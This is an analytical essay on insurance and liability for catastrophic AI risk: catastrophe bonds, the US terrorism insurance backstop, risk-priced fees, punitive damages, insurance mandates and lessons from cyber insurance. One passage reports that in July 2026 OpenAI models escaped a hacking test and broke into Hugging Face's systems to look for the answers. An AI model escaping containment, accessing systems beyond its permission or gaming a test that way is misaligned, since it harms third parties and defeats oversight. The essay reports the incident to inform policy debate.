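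The article also argues that if investors refused to buy AI bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also refuse because they didn't trust the trigger, or because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their technology shares at the same time. Hurricanes rarely do that, which is partly why ordinary cat bonds are attractive.

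Leung and colleagues reported in June 2026 that no AI catastrophe bond or government backstop had formed. They expected small groups of similar companies to try insuring themselves first, followed by pools of insurers, then bonds, and finally government backstops. In July, Trout and colleagues still described an AI mutual as something to explore. Tomei and colleagues suggest that a societal-scale incident may prompt a bond market, which would come too late to pay for that incident's losses.

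### What the terrorism backstop shows

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew from terrorism cover, which spread the damage well beyond the people and buildings hit. Trout and colleagues attribute only about $56 billion of the roughly $150 billion in US losses to lost lives and property. They blame most of the rest on fear, but builders also had to stop work on major projects because their bank loans required insurance they could no longer get.

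Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, but customers don't have to buy it, as InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains. The Treasury pays part of insurers' losses if its Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and the losses are large enough. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The Treasury then pays 80% of the remaining losses, up to an overall limit of $100 billion a year. Losses from an accidental AI malfunction would not qualify, however large.

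The programme brought terrorism cover back, but insurers pay no premium for the government's guarantee. Trout and colleagues call it "a straight subsidy" and say in a footnote that there is evidence of moral hazard, but not how large the effect is. "Straight" is slightly overstated, since the law lets the Treasury later recover some of its payments through surcharges on policyholders. The programme has never paid out, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026). Any moral hazard so far must therefore come from people expecting a payment.

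Moral hazard could be worse with AI than with terrorism, because a developer decides how to test its model and when to release it, while a property owner has little influence over whether terrorists attack. A free government guarantee would reduce the cost to the developer of getting those decisions wrong.

But refusing to create a backstop wouldn't remove the problem. Trout and colleagues argue that governments cannot credibly promise to let an important industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. Developers may already expect a rescue, and an explicit backstop would at least let the government demand fees and security measures in return. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which insurers couldn't produce themselves.

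The terrorism programme also shows that a temporary backstop can be hard to withdraw. Congress has renewed it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it to 2034, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The bill would also raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. An amendment described by the Casualty Actuarial Society would have limited the extension to five years and raised the industry-wide loss needed for federal payments from $200 million to $250 million, but it did not become part of the bill.

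The Senate unanimously passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the two bills differ on key thresholds. House leaders then scheduled a vote on terrorism insurance for 8 December. Newsroom America lists the vote under the Senate bill's title, which suggests that the House may accept the Senate's version.

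If an AI backstop had an expiry date, a lapse could remove cover overnight. When the US terrorism insurance programme briefly expired in December 2014, terrorism exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. Insurers have now filed thousands of AI exclusions, which could take effect in the same way.

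### Charging developers for the government's risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers for the risk of disasters it would have to pay for. Anyone training a model above a certain amount of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. If a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss, and therefore a fee that matched the risk, would be $100 million. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $1 billion.

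A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will say. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts choose "1 in 1,000" when the group predicted 15%, that answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/15, or about 0.69. If the two percentages were reversed, it would score −0.69.

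In theory this rewards honesty, because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think and so expect it to be more common than the group predicts. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout proposes ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, and fining anyone who colludes.

The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but they can still be wrong about a disaster that has never happened. Politics could also affect the price, because the government would choose the survey questions and estimate the harm. Developers would have strong reasons to lobby for a lower estimate, and voters would have little way to check it. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

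The fees might not build up a fund for victims either. Trout recommends spending them on programmes such as safety research, with larger government contributions for projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula for this kind of matching, four developers giving $1 million each would bring a project's total to $16 million, while a single developer giving $4 million would attract no matching money. If the fees went to research, taxpayers would have to fund the whole payout after a disaster.

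No payout could undo the harm of the worst disasters. But Trout also describes the scheme as a tax on the risk that developers impose on everyone else. Such a tax could still help, because developers would pay it before a disaster and could reduce it by taking less risk.

For that to work, the fee has to depend on how careful a developer is. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave its operator no reason to run it more safely. But Trout's sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions, a careful developer and a reckless one could pay the same fee for equally large training runs.

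## Judging whether compulsory insurance would make AI developers safer

Private insurers, like the government agency in Trout's scheme, would have to charge careful developers less than reckless ones. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" think insurers can do this. If they are right, compulsory insurance would prevent some disasters as well as pay for them.

The argument has three steps. First, the law makes a developer pay for the harm its models cause. Second, the developer buys insurance, so the insurer stands to lose money and has a reason to inspect the models, charge more for dangerous ones and refuse to cover the worst. Third, the developer takes precautions to lower its premium or to get cover at all.

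Insurers have played this role before. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) gives the example of American car insurers, who funded an institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. A post for the Institute for Law & AI by an AIUC employee gives driver training and devices that monitor driving as further examples. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

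But insurance also creates moral hazard. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and prevents an expected $60 million of damage. An uninsured developer that would have to pay for the damage has a financial reason to take the precaution, but a fully insured one doesn't unless its insurer cuts the premium by more than $50 million or makes the precaution a condition of cover. Insurance makes an industry safer only if pressure from insurers prevents more harm than their customers cause by taking less care.

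### Which harms the law makes developers pay for

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to rely on ordinary negligence law, which requires showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Trout also concedes that courts handle diffuse harms badly, such as the slow decline of local newsrooms. An insurer has no financial reason to prevent harms that never lead to a claim.

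Under strict liability, a developer must pay even if it was not at fault, so victims would have less to prove. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld warns in an abstract posted on LexBlog that it would also raise the total cost of insurance, because many victims already have health insurance for the same injuries. Consumers would pay for both policies, and the gain in safety might not be worth the extra cost.

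The European Union is moving towards strict liability for some AI harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI systems, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove fault, and a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury and damage to private property. Allen quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini's view that the reform keeps the limitations that made the original directive largely ineffective. The EU withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

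American states have mostly chosen disclosure over liability. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made some developers liable for harm, then signed one in 2025 that requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. The 2025 law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion of damage, although victims can still sue under ordinary law. Illinois and New York require frontier developers to obtain outside audits, and Illinois also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would require an outside check every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

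None of these measures requires a developer to buy insurance. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for such a requirement, modelled on the one for nuclear power.

### Whether developers could pay

Liability also stops deterring a company from causing further harm once the damages exceed what it can pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in Noema that an AI system could kill a million people, and that the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. A disaster twice as bad would cost the company no more.

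Trout examined whether developers could pay a $20 billion claim, his upper limit for private insurance. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It was less certain that Anthropic and OpenAI could. Investors valued them at roughly $60 billion and $300 billion, but much of that value lay in their staff and software, which victims could not easily turn into cash. Both companies might have raised the money from investors, unless the disaster scared them away.

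Those valuations date from the first half of 2025, and both companies have grown a lot since. Allen reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds and was considering using investors' money for future settlements. This suggests that Anthropic can absorb a loss in the low billions, but not necessarily one over ten times larger.

Insurance would add little. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, or 1.5% of Trout's hypothetical claim. Insurers might not pay even that in every case. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that negligent design had made its social media addictive.

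OpenAI's standard terms also cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply to people who have no contract with OpenAI, and they could be most of the victims in a catastrophe.

### Making smaller accidents more expensive

Weil proposes addressing uninsurable disasters through punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. A developer that could not pay for a disaster would instead pay extra after a smaller accident that revealed the same danger.

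Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but the developer would pay almost none of it. The same flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a smaller accident with $50 million of damage. Ordinary compensation for that accident costs the developer an average of $500,000 a year. To make the developer also bear the $100 million expected annual loss from the disaster, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because that accident happens once a century on average. Fixing the flaw would then save the developer about $100 million a year.

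An incident in July 2026 shows why ordinary compensation can be too low. Allen recounts that OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. They caused little damage, so compensation would probably be small. But models that can escape and attack another company could do far more harm another time.

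Courts would have difficulty choosing the amount. If the chance of the $1 trillion disaster were 1 in 1,000, the correct award would be $100 billion, but courts would have no claims history from which to work out which probability was right. An award that large could also bankrupt the developer, which would bring back the original problem.

American law would also have to change. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $450 million, which would add only $4.5 million to the developer's expected annual cost. California and New York generally forbid insurers to pay punitive damages. Insurers there would have no reason to charge for the risk, so the developer would have to respond to the threat of punitive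 damages without pressure from higher premiums.

### Two ways to require insurance

Trout argues that the details of a mandate matter more than whether one exists, and he compares a version he expects to fail with one he supports:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Risks covered | A wide range, including small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
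| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Widely allowed | Not for the named catastrophes, such as infrastructure failure or chemical and biological attacks |
| Captives | Allowed | Banned |

A captive is an insurer that a company owns to cover its own risks. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some purposes, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored them. A captive can satisfy a legal requirement to carry insurance, but the money for claims still comes from the parent company unless the captive buys reinsurance. A captive also has little reason to challenge its owner's decisions.

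Under the broad mandate, Trout expects insurers to compete for customers, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims before working out what to charge. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives. Businesses would better understand what their policies covered, but the developers most able to cause a catastrophe would face almost no new pressure.

The narrow mandate requires $2 billion of cover, four times the roughly $500 million that Trout thinks is the most a developer could buy. He expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of a policy's limit, so a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. At the same rates, the required cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but no insurer has offered it at that price.

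A law requiring insurance that developers couldn't buy would amount to a ban on frontier development, which Trout does not want. He would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't form one. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026), who co-founded AIUC, also favours a mutual, which would enforce standards and review its members' incidents.

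Either arrangement would probably leave one insurer covering every frontier developer. Trout sees this as an advantage because a monopoly insurer keeps the benefits of its own safety research. But he also sees a serious problem, which is that the insurer could reduce its payouts by keeping the whole industry's standards low, since courts in negligence cases tend to judge a company against normal practice in its industry. Strict liability removes that incentive, so the narrow mandate depends on a change in American liability law that legislators have not made.

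Developers might also take much the same risks even if they had to be able to pay for an accident. In 2024 Trout argued for compulsory insurance largely because developers could not pay for a catastrophe. By 2025 he thought other problems were at least as important, including the race for market share and overconfident founders. He doesn't think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

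If he is right, a $200 million premium is unlikely to change their behaviour either. The mandate would influence developers mainly through the insurer's ability to refuse cover, since a developer could not legally operate without it. The insurer would act much like a licensing authority, and its value would depend on whether it could recognise a dangerous model.

### What happened with cyber insurance

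The main evidence that insurers would fail at this task comes from cybersecurity. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a 2012 US Department of Homeland Security meeting on how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to learn which defences worked, then offer discounts to customers who adopted them. The market grew, but security mostly did not improve as they had hoped.

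Schwarcz and Wolff, professors of law and cybersecurity policy, give several reasons. Companies hid most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future losses. Insurers also struggled to assess their customers. They relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second check at login besides the password) even if it had forgotten to enable it on some old accounts. A proper inspection would have cost more and might have driven the customer to a competitor. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing.

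Insurers also had little evidence about which defences to demand. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims could use the record in court against the customer. Without that record, the insurer could not learn how to prevent the next attack. Insurers also excluded or limited cover for catastrophic losses, which mattered most, because so many companies depended on the same software.

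They expect AI insurers, too, to do more to help developers avoid liability than to prevent harm. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and could become frequent enough to study. For most other AI risks, they want governments to directly require incident reports, audits and tests.

Neither essay compares attacks on insured and uninsured companies, so the size of the failure remains unclear. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, claims instead that cyber insurers raised standards across the economy, but it offers no measurements either. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to grow like cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion American business. That growth does not show that cyber insurance made companies safer,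 because an insurer can make money by pricing attacks correctly on average without preventing any of them.

Trout has three replies. Insurers can demand specific precautions even if they can't price them, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. Crude prices can still discourage dangerous activity, because a developer that deploys its models more widely would pay more. And a mutual could borrow engineers from the developers it insured, which would give it expertise that ordinary insurers lack.

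The first reply does not answer the complaint that insurers failed to check whether customers had carried out those precautions properly. The second could slow the whole industry, but a careful developer would still pay as much as a reckless one of the same size. The third creates a conflict of interest, since the borrowed engineers would be judging their own employers or their employers' rivals.

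Trout's narrow mandate would avoid one problem that cyber insurers faced, because customers could not leave for a less demanding competitor. Premiums of more than $100 million per developer could also pay for a permanent team of inspectors. But even excellent inspectors would not know which safeguards prevent an AI catastrophe, because none has happened for them to study. The nuclear inspectors had an easier job because engineers understood the physics of the reactors they inspected.

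### Whether private rules would delay public ones

Relying on insurers may also discourage governments from developing their own expertise. Schwarcz and Wolff blame this reliance for a lost decade in cybersecurity. Congress did not require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

Trout takes the worry seriously but points out that insurers sometimes help regulators. Car insurers, for example, lobbied the US government to require airbags. Allen adds that Congress debated cybersecurity laws from the mid-1990s on but passed only narrow ones, so without private rules there may have been none. The danger seems greatest if a government treats an insurance mandate as a reason not to collect incident reports or test models itself, though a law could require insurance, incident reporting and government testing together.

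### Where safety and faster adoption conflict

Allen supports a larger role for insurers for a different reason. He worries that businesses will avoid AI if they cannot insure it, and he makes four proposals to prevent this:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents. Most reports would be voluntary and anonymous, but a new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
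- Federal and state regulators would agree how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI.
- Congress would prepare a government backstop for catastrophic losses, layered like the nuclear scheme.
- Governments would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems against safety standards. Companies that passed would gain legal advantages.

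The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored Allen's report, developed the idea of these verification organisations.

The database would help with both adoption and safety, and even Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory incident reporting. But Allen would protect the reports from being used in lawsuits so that companies would be willing to file them. This would give insurers better data but deny victims evidence they may need to win, and fewer successful claims would mean less pressure on developers to make AI safer. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials from President Trump's AI task force recommended this protection in November.

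The legal advantages for verified systems create a sharper conflict. Under an Ohio bill that Allen treats as a model, courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for the kinds of harm its verification covered. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material lie to the verifier, or concealment of a danger discovered later. A merely careless developer would usually escape liability, so its insurer would have less to lose and less reason to look for carelessness.

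Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose their own verifiers. He would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer risks its own money. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier would still need developers to hire it. Allen also argues that insurers' money would remain at stake alongside the verification. Less of it would be at stake if verification blocked most of the claims.

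The aims of encouraging adoption and preventing catastrophe conflict most when no insurer will cover a model. Allen sees a lack of insurance as a barrier to adoption and would prepare a government backstop to help remove it. For someone mainly worried about catastrophe, the insurers' refusal may be a good reason to delay the model's release.
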